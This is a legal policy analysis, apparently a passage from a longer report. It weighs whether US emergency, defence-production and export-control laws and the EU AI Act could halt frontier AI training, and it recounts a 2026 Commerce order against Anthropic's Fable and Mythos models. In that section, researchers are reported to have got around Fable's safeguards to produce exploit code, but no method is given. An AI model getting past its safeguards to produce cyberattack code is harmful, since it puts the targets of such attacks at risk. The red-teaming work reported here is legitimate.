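Even if the customer is foreign, AI companies would cite an exception in IEEPA. The Berman Amendment of 1988 bars the president from using the Act to regulate the import or export of "informational materials", such as books, films and photographs. Congress broadened it in 1994 to cover information in any format.

The most important test so far of IEEPA's exemption for informational materials involved TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. In 2020 President Trump tried to ban the app under IEEPA, using the emergency he had declared in Executive Order 13873. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions that autumn, partly because the exemption covered the videos people shared. Congress passed a law aimed at TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

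It is unclear how the exemption applies to a model's weights, the parameters that training produces. Weights are information in the everyday sense, and the amendment covers any format. But weights control what a computer does and no person can read them, a distinction the Institute for Law & AI draws when discussing free speech. The exemption leaves out some exports that the government controls for national-security reasons, so officials might narrow it by putting weights under such controls.

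A model's answers look more like the books and films in the statute, but the Treasury has long read the exemption as covering only material that already exists when the parties make their deal, and a chatbot's answer does not exist until someone asks a question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Anthropic's Fable 5, raised the exemption in June 2026 when it sued over the Commerce Department's order. Its complaint argued that the order exceeded both IEEPA and the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

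The exemption for informational materials matters less for a halt on training than for a ban on using models. Chips are not informational materials, and renting out raw computing power is hard to describe as exporting information. A company training inside the United States is not importing or exporting anything, so it would do better to challenge a halt under the foreign-interest requirement.

### What the tariff decision left in place

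The Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources* six to three on 20 February 2026. All six justices in the majority agreed that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. They noted that Congress mentions duties when it lets a president impose them, and that no president before 2025 had used IEEPA for tariffs.

The majority split over the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts, with Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, applied it and refused to make an exception for emergency laws. Justice Kagan, with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case. The Congressional Research Service notes that this part of Roberts's opinion is not binding because only three justices endorsed it.

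Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He argued that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports and that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs. He also found it odd that a president could block all imports from China but could not charge a one-dollar tariff on them.

The Court did not question the power to block or prohibit, and it declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. A ban on chip imports or foreign cloud customers therefore looks legally safer than a tariff did, although a court could still apply the major questions doctrine to a ban large enough to disrupt the whole industry.

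The opinions weigh against using IEEPA to stop a purely domestic training run. The majority described the Act's powers as "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and a company does not engage in foreign commerce merely by training a model. Roberts's group would probably ask why nobody in the previous half century had found a power in the Act to stop domestic research. Justice Jackson relied on the same 1977 House report that excludes domestic transactions. Even Kavanaugh described the Act as a power over international economic transactions, though his view of foreign affairs might make him more receptive if the order carried out an agreement with other governments.

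### Whether an activated treaty would help

A treaty would make the first steps easier, because a president could show that other governments saw the same danger and that an American breach would damage the country's foreign policy. But although China, for example, might care a great deal whether a training run in Texas stopped, the treaty would not give any foreign country or national a property interest in the company's chips.

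The president's lawyers would probably rely on *Dames & Moore*. President Carter had agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts as part of the deal that freed the hostages. The Supreme Court found no authority in the text of IEEPA for suspending the claims, but it upheld the suspension, partly because Congress had long accepted that presidents settle Americans' claims against foreign governments. The Court also took IEEPA as a sign that Congress accepted broad executive action in such a crisis.

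Presidents have no comparable history of closing domestic laboratories to honour an agreement. The Supreme Court stressed in *Dames & Moore* that its ruling was narrow, and repeated the point in 2026. After *Medellín*, a treaty that needs legislation to take effect would be a particularly weak basis for extending that ruling.

### The most an order could do

The legally strongest order under IEEPA might be one that restricts foreign sales. The Institute for Law & AI suggested that the government could require American developers to pass safety evaluations before selling AI services abroad. In a halt, the president could similarly forbid foreign sales by any company with a training run above the threshold, and license them again once the run stopped. Because those sales involve foreign customers, the order would have a much stronger case for meeting the foreign-interest requirement.

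Many companies would rather pause a training run than lose their foreign revenue. But a company with enough money could give up that revenue and keep training, and others would sue under the Berman Amendment. A judge might also conclude that the president was in effect regulating domestic training. IEEPA is therefore better suited to closing foreign routes around a halt than to ordering the halt itself.

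Whether IEEPA reaches domestic training depends mostly on whether a foreign investor's stake in an American company counts as an "interest" in the company's own chips. If it does, IEEPA covers most frontier developers, and the main remaining dispute is over the major questions doctrine. Otherwise, officials need another statute to halt any training run without a more direct foreign tie. Courts are unlikely to decide the question until a president uses IEEPA to order a halt and a company sues. Congress could settle it sooner by amending section 1702, but legislators willing to do that could probably pass a dedicated halt law instead.

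## Whether the Defense Production Act can stop production as well as compel it

The Defense Production Act of 1950 has no foreign-interest requirement, so a president can use it to give an American company orders about its own chips in its own building. The harder problem is that a halt order differs from the Act's original purpose. Congress passed the Act in the first months of the Korean War so that industry would supply the armed forces, but a halt order would tell a company to stop making something when the military had not asked it to stop.

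### The Act expires on 11 December

Most of the Act's provisions are temporary, and Congress has lately renewed them for only a few months at a time. They lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived them that November and then extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the latest extension was part of a stopgap funding law, which passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48. The relevant section, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), changes only the expiry date, from 30 September to 11 December 2026.

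*December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that by 30 November Congress had passed nothing to follow the stopgap. The White House has reportedly suggested funding the government until 31 March, and some Democrats prefer February. Whichever date Congress picks, it will probably include another short extension of the Act in the funding bill. But the Act has lapsed at least twice in the past forty years, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, and the lapse that began in October 1990 lasted through all the fighting in the Gulf War.

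Four sections are permanent:

- Section 104 bars wage and price controls unless Congress approves them.
- Section 707 protects anyone who obeys an order under the Act from being sued for it, even if a court later finds the order invalid.
- Section 708 covers voluntary agreements between companies.
- Section 721 covers the review of foreign investments.

During a lapse, officials could still approve an agreement between AI companies, but they could not issue new orders about chips or demand reports. This matters a great deal for a halt that lasts years, because its opponents would only have to block a renewal, rather than get a repeal past the president as they would with a permanent statute.

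### What counts as national defense

Every order under the Act has to promote the "national defense", which the Act defines to include much more than military work. The definition covers energy production, homeland security, space, stockpiling, and the protection of critical infrastructure. It also covers emergency preparedness, which includes measures to limit the harm from both natural and human-caused disasters.

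Government lawyers could fit a halt into this definition fairly easily by arguing that the next generation of models might help attackers break into power grids and hospitals, and that stopping the training protects both. An international agreement would add less to their case than it might seem. The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* quotes a statement of purpose that mentions "foreign policy objectives", but the operative definition does not include keeping promises to other governments.

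Presidents have interpreted the term "national defense" very broadly. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $425 million for upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" under presidents of both parties.

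These examples offer only limited support for a halt, because the energy projects received money under Title III of the Act, which covers loans, purchases and subsidies. A company that receives a subsidy has no reason to ask a court whether its pipeline serves national defence. A halt would depend on the power to give orders in Title I, and a company ordered to stop work would have good reason to challenge the order on that ground.

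### The threat to Anthropic

Title I gives the president two main powers. The priority power lets him require a company to accept a government contract and perform it before its other work. Agencies use this power routinely, mostly for military purchases. The allocation power lets him direct how companies use their facilities, services and materials, on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires.

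The February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed how uncertain both powers are when officials apply them to AI. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat to use the Act against the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons could mean either of two demands.

If Hegseth wanted the existing model without the contractual limits, the government could say it was buying the same product on different terms. Under the Commerce Department's regulation, a company may refuse a priority order if the buyer rejects its usual terms of sale, but the department can override the refusal. The government could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the president set conditions. Anthropic would reply that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to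 anyone without them. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

Hegseth might instead have wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refused, which looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has argued that if Congress meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily sell, it should have said so clearly. Some agencies read the Act more broadly, and its definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But Rozenshtein expected the major questions doctrine to count against that reading, and forced retraining would also raise unsettled free speech questions.

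Hegseth chose the supply chain designation instead, so no judge ruled on these questions. The threat may still have been useful to him, since a company has to consider the risk of losing in court.

A halt order differs from both demands because the government would not be asking for a product. The priority power would therefore help little, and officials would have to rely on the allocation power. Rozenshtein's reading of that power favors their case, but he also makes the more general point that an order gets harder to defend the further it strays from priority access to existing products, which counts against a halt order.

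### Car factories, gold mines and colour television

Officials once used the allocation power, and its wartime predecessor, to stop whole lines of business, but they have barely used it since the Korean War. Much of the allocation power's wording comes from the Second War Powers Act of March 1942 and the laws it amended. These laws let the president allocate materials and facilities once he was satisfied that defence needs would cause a shortage.

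Early in 1942 the US government ordered carmakers to stop building passenger cars for civilians. The industry had made more than three million in 1941. The last cars left the assembly lines in February, and the factories made tanks, trucks and aircraft parts until 1945.

The gold mines are an even better model for an AI halt, because the order closing them restricted the use of materials and equipment rather than outlawing gold mining itself. In October 1942 the War Production Board, which ran the wartime economy, issued Limitation Order L-208. It told the owners of all but the smallest mines that after seven days they could not use any material, facility or equipment to dig new ore, and it gave them sixty days to close down everything except maintenance. The board wanted the miners and machinery for copper and other metals that the war effort needed. The owners later sued for compensation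 and lost. An official today could likewise bar companies from using chips, cloud services or a data centre to continue a training run above the threshold.

Officials also used the present Act to ban some construction and manufacturing. In October 1950 they forbade builders to start work on racetracks, bowling alleys and other places of amusement, to save building materials. A year later the head of defence mobilisation asked the broadcaster CBS to stop making colour television sets, which had just gone on sale. CBS agreed, and in November 1951 a government order banned the production of colour sets for the public. Officials said the country needed the materials and electronics engineers for defence. They lifted the ban in March 1953.

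The ban on colour television sets may be the closest precedent. It was a ban on a new electronic product under the same statute, and it left companies free to make the older version. But CBS was selling very few colour sets and had little reason to fight, so the courts never tested the order. The president also had more power under the Act in 1950 than he has today, because Congress let several parts of it expire in 1953, including the power to requisition property, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. The Act now lets a president tell a company how to use its chips but not take them.

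The Commerce Department's current regulation still provides for stopping production. It describes three kinds of allocation order:

- A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for government orders.
- A directive makes it do something or refrain from doing it, which can include stopping production or not using certain facilities for a given purpose.
- An allotment caps how much of a material, service or facility may go to a particular use.

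The Act can be used to stop production, since an allotment of zero for frontier training, or a directive against it, would in effect be a halt order. It is much less clear whether the Act can be used when stopping production is itself the goal.

### When nobody needs the chips

In 1942 and 1951 officials stopped one activity to supply another. Steel went from cars to tanks, and miners were supposed to go from gold to copper. A halt on frontier AI would not be meant to supply anything else. It would work equally well whether the chips went back to running models for customers or sat idle.

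The Supreme Court considered a related question in *Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944). Officials had cut off a fuel-oil dealer in Washington for breaking the rationing rules. The Court upheld the order, reasoning that a president who could send materials to the most efficient factories could also keep oil away from a wasteful dealer. It added that officials could not use the allocation power simply to punish the dealer. The case supports withholding a resource from a particular user, but it ties that power to distributing something scarce.

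The text of the Act creates a similar problem. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) sets out two extra findings the president must make to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The first is that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defence, which is easy enough to show for advanced AI chips. The second is that defence requirements for the material cannot otherwise be met without serious dislocation and hardship in the civilian market. In a halt, defence would require that nobody use the chips in a certain way, which is hard to describe as a requirement for the chips themselves.

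Government lawyers might be able to avoid the extra findings, which apply to a "material", because the allocation power also covers services and facilities. An order about data-centre capacity or cloud computing might therefore need no finding of scarcity. But the Commerce Department's regulation limits allocation to cases where supply is too short for defence needs, or where priority orders would badly disrupt the economy. The department could amend the regulation, but a company challenging the order in court would point to the recent change.

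Allocating electricity is a less promising route. The Act classifies energy as a critical material, but Congress specified that this gives the president no new power to allocate electricity.

The central argument, that allocating resources away from frontier training would in effect forbid it, is about half right. Farber (2026) writes in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that the Act "seems to contemplate fairly heavy-handed economic control", and a judge who reads only the allocation clause might well uphold a halt. But a judge who applies the major questions doctrine would probably count it against a halt that no order in seventy-six years of practice has aimed only to prevent an activity. The second approach seems more likely, at least after the tariff decision, in which three justices refused to exempt emergency laws from the doctrine.

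The government would have a much stronger legal case if it really needed the computing power. Suppose it wanted 100,000 chips to search the software of banks and power grids for security flaws before attackers found them. It could place priority orders or set aside the capacity, and a training run that needed the same chips would have to wait. But the government would have to pay about $2.6 billion a year for 100,000 chips at $3 per chip per hour, and a halt would have to cover several companies with clusters at least that large. Officials would also need to keep finding useful defence work for the chips for as long as the halt lasted, and a court would closely scrutinize any that sat idle.

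Even a valid order would carry a weak criminal penalty. Wilfully disobeying an order under Title I can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, compared with up to 20 years under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The fine is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on a training run, but the possibility of prison is serious for its executives, and the government can also ask a court for an injunction.

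Congress may soon narrow Title I. A House committee approved H.R. 7688 by 41 votes to 0 in April. The bill would extend the Act to 2031 but limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the same limit applied to allocation, a president would have to declare an emergency before ordering a halt. That would be a modest obstacle, because he could declare one himself without having to show that the threat came from abroad.

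### Finding the training runs

Officials must know about a training run before they can stop it, and the Act is more useful for finding runs than for stopping them. Section 705 lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when necessary to administer the Act or to study whether American industry can meet defence needs. The Commerce Department regularly uses this power to survey manufacturers.

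President Biden relied on this power in October 2023. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and what happened when testers tried to make the model do dangerous things. Owners of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second had to report the clusters' locations and total computing power.

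The department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No court ruled on the reporting duty. The Biden administration said it needed to know whether the military could depend on the industry's models. Rozenshtein notes that the episode makes it harder for a company to claim that the Act does not cover AI at all. The episode is weaker evidence about Title I, because reporting a training run is a far smaller burden than ending it.

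A president who expected a halt could bring the duty back by executive order, before any vote. In the example of the company in Texas, officials would then know about the run before it started. Inspections during the halt would be easier to challenge, because if Title I does not authorise the halt itself, a company could argue that policing the halt is not part of administering the Act.

### An agreement to pause

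Section 708 lets officials bring companies together to write a voluntary agreement, without issuing an order, if the president finds a possible direct threat to national defence. The agreement takes effect once the responsible official certifies that it is necessary and the attorney general finds that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose. A company that follows the agreement has a defence against federal and state antitrust suits. During an emergency, the company can also have a defence against customers who sue for breach of contract.

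A government official runs the companies' meetings, and the antitrust agencies monitor them. A company loses its antitrust defence if it acted in order to violate antitrust law. An agreement expires after at most five years unless officials approve it again.

Section 708 might also cover an agreement among companies to pause together. Existing agreements mostly help companies supply more of something. Shipping lines have one for carrying military cargo, and in August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency put one in place for making and distributing medical supplies during the pandemic. A pause would mean agreeing to produce less, but section 708 does not limit agreements to increasing output. It requires that an agreement help provide for the national defence, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure, and it does not require a finding of scarcity. The argument is untested,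 but it seems considerably stronger than the argument for a ban under the allocation power, partly because companies would take part voluntarily.

Section 708's antitrust defence would address Amodei's worry about whether rivals may legally coordinate. Officials could turn part of President Trump's voluntary accord into a section 708 agreement with a compute threshold and a date.

A company could refuse to join a voluntary agreement to pause under the Act, or could leave it later. The Act's antitrust defence applies to American law, so European regulators could object to the same pause. The process is also slow. The pandemic agreement took effect nearly five months after President Trump authorised officials to negotiate one, and many training runs would finish in that time.

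### The likeliest use in a halt

The most defensible way to use the Act would begin before the international vote, with officials restoring the reporting duty and negotiating a section 708 agreement that takes effect when the vote passes. After the vote passed, they could use the priority power to get monitoring equipment installed quickly, because that is an ordinary purchase of something the government needs. They could also set aside new chips for defence work where such work existed.

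If every frontier developer joined the agreement, the United States could probably keep its commitment for a while without ordering anyone to stop. If one refused, officials would have to decide whether to issue an allocation order against it. Few of the other companies would stay in a voluntary pause while a rival kept training, so a single refusal could force the government to defend in court a ban based on an Act that Congress might let expire before the judge ruled.

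## What the June 2026 order against Anthropic shows about export controls

Export controls are the only older power that American officials have used to take a frontier AI model away from its users. In June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models worldwide in about five hours. The order did not stop the company from training new models.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable and Mythos

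On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and went to the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners that defend computer systems.

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe. Anthropic left them running.

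The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg later saw a copy. Its main sentence, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence to provide the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The company faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off all users because it could not check their nationality, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

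Access to the models returned in stages. On 26 June a second letter let a list of approved organisations use Mythos and gave Anthropic's foreign employees access again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them, according to the German broadcaster DW. Fable returned on 1 July.

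### Two accounts of the reason

Lutnick's letter gave no reason. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get a working cyberweapon out of Fable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk. When a member asked who had made it, he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

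Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic says that weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable's safeguards before and after a fix and found them extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with Kessler's account, unless the centre changed its assessment. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government had overreacted.

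The two sides may also have been applying different tests. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between testing whether a model adds to what an attacker can already do and testing whether it has a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic defended itself only on the first test. The second would justify controls on nearly every frontier model.

### The law behind the letter

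Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 to control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Act has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, so it is more dependable than the Defense Production Act. It also doesn't require the president to declare an emergency.

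The Bureau of Industry and Security usually controls an item by publishing a rule. It can act faster with an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named item or recipient. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the bureau has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and has often followed them with public restrictions. The letter to Anthropic was broader than any previously known.

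An export normally crosses a border, but under the deemed export rule, a company also exports technology by revealing it to a foreigner inside the United States. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled designs to a French colleague, the law treats that as an export to France.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Neither fits the order well.

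Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 lets the commerce secretary impose interim controls on emerging technology, including by informing a company that it needs a licence. But the text in the U.S. Code covers only technology "identified" through an interdepartmental process with a period for public comment. Kessler testified that the order had no interagency review and needed none, because "is informed" letters do not go through the process used for licence applications. His explanation covers such letters in general but doesn't address the requirements of section 4817. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the required process. The government's best reply may be that in 2018 it invited comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that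 included AI, although inviting comments on a technology does not amount to identifying it.

Section 4817 also forbids controls on anything that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act exempts, including informational materials, so the dispute over whether a model counts as information arises here too.

The other provision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, applies when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in China, Russia and a few other countries. But the order covered all foreigners, including a Canadian programmer working for a law firm. Government lawyers could say that foreign spies sign up under false names, so only a worldwide ban would keep them out. That argument has some force, but it would also justify a worldwide ban on almost anything sold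 online.

### Whether using a model exports it

Even a valid control on the models would have covered ordinary users only if using a model counts as exporting it. When someone in Toronto types a question to Fable, the model's weights stay on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud providers, and only an answer crosses the border. The user never sees the weights or the source code.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's earlier positions mostly favour Anthropic. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. According to the Harvard Law Review, a 2016 rule distinguished revealing a technology from giving someone "potential access" to it. Under the bureau's *§ 734.13 Export*, the deemed export rule covers source code "but not object code", the machine-readable version of a program. Giving object code to a foreigner in the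 United States is therefore not a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

That comparison weakens the government's argument based on distillation, in which a rival asks a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Distillation copies abilities without revealing the weights, much as reverse engineering recovers a program's workings from its object code. The government could reply that distillation is proven, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of using it. Hoefer mentions a report, based on a single source, that officials acted partly because a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it.

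Rozenshtein has suggested that the government could better argue that some of the models' answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But the letter controlled two whole models, and most of their answers have nothing to do with attacks. To justify a blanket ban, Rozenshtein notes, the government would then have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

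The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let the bureau control remote access to an item as well as its export. In late June, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging Congress to enact it, and the Senate does not appear to have passed it since. The bill weakens the government's case, because the House would hardly have needed to grant a power that the bureau already had.

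The Senate's version is narrower and covers only rented computing infrastructure, and only customers tied to countries such as China, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, recommends a broader definition of infrastructure. The Senate text would probably not cover a foreigner chatting with Fable. It would be more useful in a halt, because officials could, without declaring an emergency, stop a Chinese developer from renting an American cluster. Neither version would affect an American company using its own chips.

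### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech brought the only known legal challenge to the order, and Anthropic was not a party to the suit. The company, based in San Jose, makes software for lawyers and employs programmers in Canada who lost access to Fable. It sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

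Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which left the judge little to decide. No court appears to have ruled on the merits of *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, so the questions about access and release are still open.

Legion would have had a hard case even if the order had lasted. The U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part people usually use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that an official went beyond the statute altogether or violated the Constitution. But in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared the first kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate attempt unlikely to succeed. An export-control order with a weak legal basis could therefore last longer in court than a comparable order under another law.

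### Why the order would not stop a training run

A company that trains a model on its own servers in Texas exports nothing. The letter's phrase "transfer (in-country)" doesn't cover that training either, because in the regulations it means a change of user or use inside a foreign country. The rules also restrict some things Americans do without exporting anything, but ordinary training isn't one of them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, these restrictions concern support for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons and for certain foreign military intelligence services.

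The remaining option is to apply the deemed export rule to the company's staff. Weights and source code are much easier to describe as technology than a chatbot's answers are. A new letter could name the model in training and require a licence before any foreign employee saw its weights, code or technical plans. The requirement would also cover conversations about them. *Deemed Export*, a guide from SLAC, the Stanford physics laboratory, lists spoken exchanges of controlled technology as a form of release.

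Such a letter might well interrupt a run for a few days while managers worked out who could still use which systems, and some would pause the run rather than risk prison. But the June order worked so quickly because Anthropic did not know who its users were. Every American employer already knows the immigration status of its staff, because it has to check their right to work.

The company would also have many staff left, because citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals", such as refugees, are exempt, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* explains. Once a training run has started, the daily work is mostly watching for hardware faults, restarting from checkpoints and adjusting settings. A large developer could probably hand this work to exempt staff within a week or two and move its foreign researchers to older models. Makers of rockets and weapons have worked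 under similar restrictions for decades.

The lasting damage would be to research, since many of the people who design new models hold temporary visas. Rozenshtein warned in June that controls on weights would make it very difficult for American developers to hire foreign talent. That would slow a company over several years, which makes it a poor substitute for a halt order that takes effect on a given day. The effect would also depend on employees' citizenship rather than the size of a company's training runs. A small developer whose key engineers are all on temporary visas might have to stop while a larger one continued.

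A ban on foreigners could even hinder an international halt. The June order shut out the UK's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models, and kept foreign employees at Anthropic from helping fix the flaw that worried the government. Inspectors sent by the other parties to an agreement would also be foreigners, so any such order would have to exempt them.

### Keeping a saved run in the country, and pressing a company to stop

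Export controls would be much better at preventing a company from moving its work abroad. A developer that stopped work in Texas and sent its latest checkpoint to a data centre in another country would clearly be exporting the weights. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put some weights on the control list, but the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could publish a new control using an existing category for items not yet on the list. An international agreement would help, because the Export Control Reform Act names meeting the country's "declared international obligations" as one purpose of export controls.

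Officials could also restrict a company's finished models until it stopped training, much as they might forbid its foreign sales under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Such pressure can be effective. Anthropic complied with the June order the same evening and later made commitments that no statute required. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the administration's voluntary process for new models. One person familiar with the events called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

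Such a letter would be as open to challenge as a ban on foreign sales, and the threat would have little effect on a developer that used its newest models only inside the company. Companies also now have a strong reason to learn who their users are. This is hard because, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains, a foreigner may reach a model through a customer's software without logging in to it. But a company that managed it could respond to the next letter by cutting off only its foreign users.

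## Emergency powers in the European Union, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Canada

A company ordered to stop a training run in Texas could send its latest checkpoint to a data centre in France, Britain or Canada and continue there, unless those governments could also order a halt. None of them has a law written specifically to halt AI training. The European Union can restrict AI models on its market, while Britain and Canada have general emergency statutes. The Netherlands matters mainly because a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

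### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

The EU's AI Act is one of the seven instruments in which Perez found binding rules on stopping. Its main power over the largest models belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a developer restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

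The Commission needs a more specific finding to require the developer to reduce a risk. It must first have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". Officials can hold talks with the developer beforehand and make its promises binding. Article 93 sets no time limit on these measures. A developer can challenge them in the EU's courts in Luxembourg but must comply in the meantime unless the judges suspend the measure.

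The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Lucilla Sioli, who directs its AI Office, said it might restrict a model's availability "in extreme cases", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. The powers cover foreign companies that offer models in the EU. A lawyer at Sidley Austin told The Next Web that the Commission can also fine a company just for blocking an evaluation.

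### Whether the AI Act covers training

A developer restricts, withdraws or recalls a model after finishing it. Article 2(8) of the Act also exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. A company partway through a training run in Paris would therefore have a good argument that the Commission has no power over the run.

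The European Commission interprets the Act more broadly. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and developers of the most capable models should assess and reduce risks from then on. Developers should also estimate their compute before training starts. If the model will pass 10^25 operations, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, even if training has not finished. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In a halt, the notifications would still give European officials much of the list of training runs that American officials lack.

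It is not obvious how a developer can have duties during an activity that the Act exempts. Perhaps the duties apply only if the developer later releases the model in the EU. In that case, the Commission could punish a careless developer afterwards but could not stop the run. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, finds it unclear which stages of development Article 2(8) exempts. The exemption might cover early experiments, pre-training and the later training that improves a model, or only some of these.

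The developer's argument is weaker if the model is already on sale. Under the guidelines, further training by the same developer is part of the same model's lifecycle, so the Commission could evaluate the model and request a pause in its training as a way to reduce the risk. That would be a novel use of Article 93, but the exemption would no longer clearly protect the developer.

The Act may also cover models that a company uses only internally. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system of its own and puts that system into service. Pistillo argues that this includes internal systems, and that a separate exemption for scientific research does not protect models used to develop products. If the company in Paris were using an unreleased model to help design its successor, the Commission might be able to restrict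 the older model. This would slow the company, but its engineers could keep training the successor.

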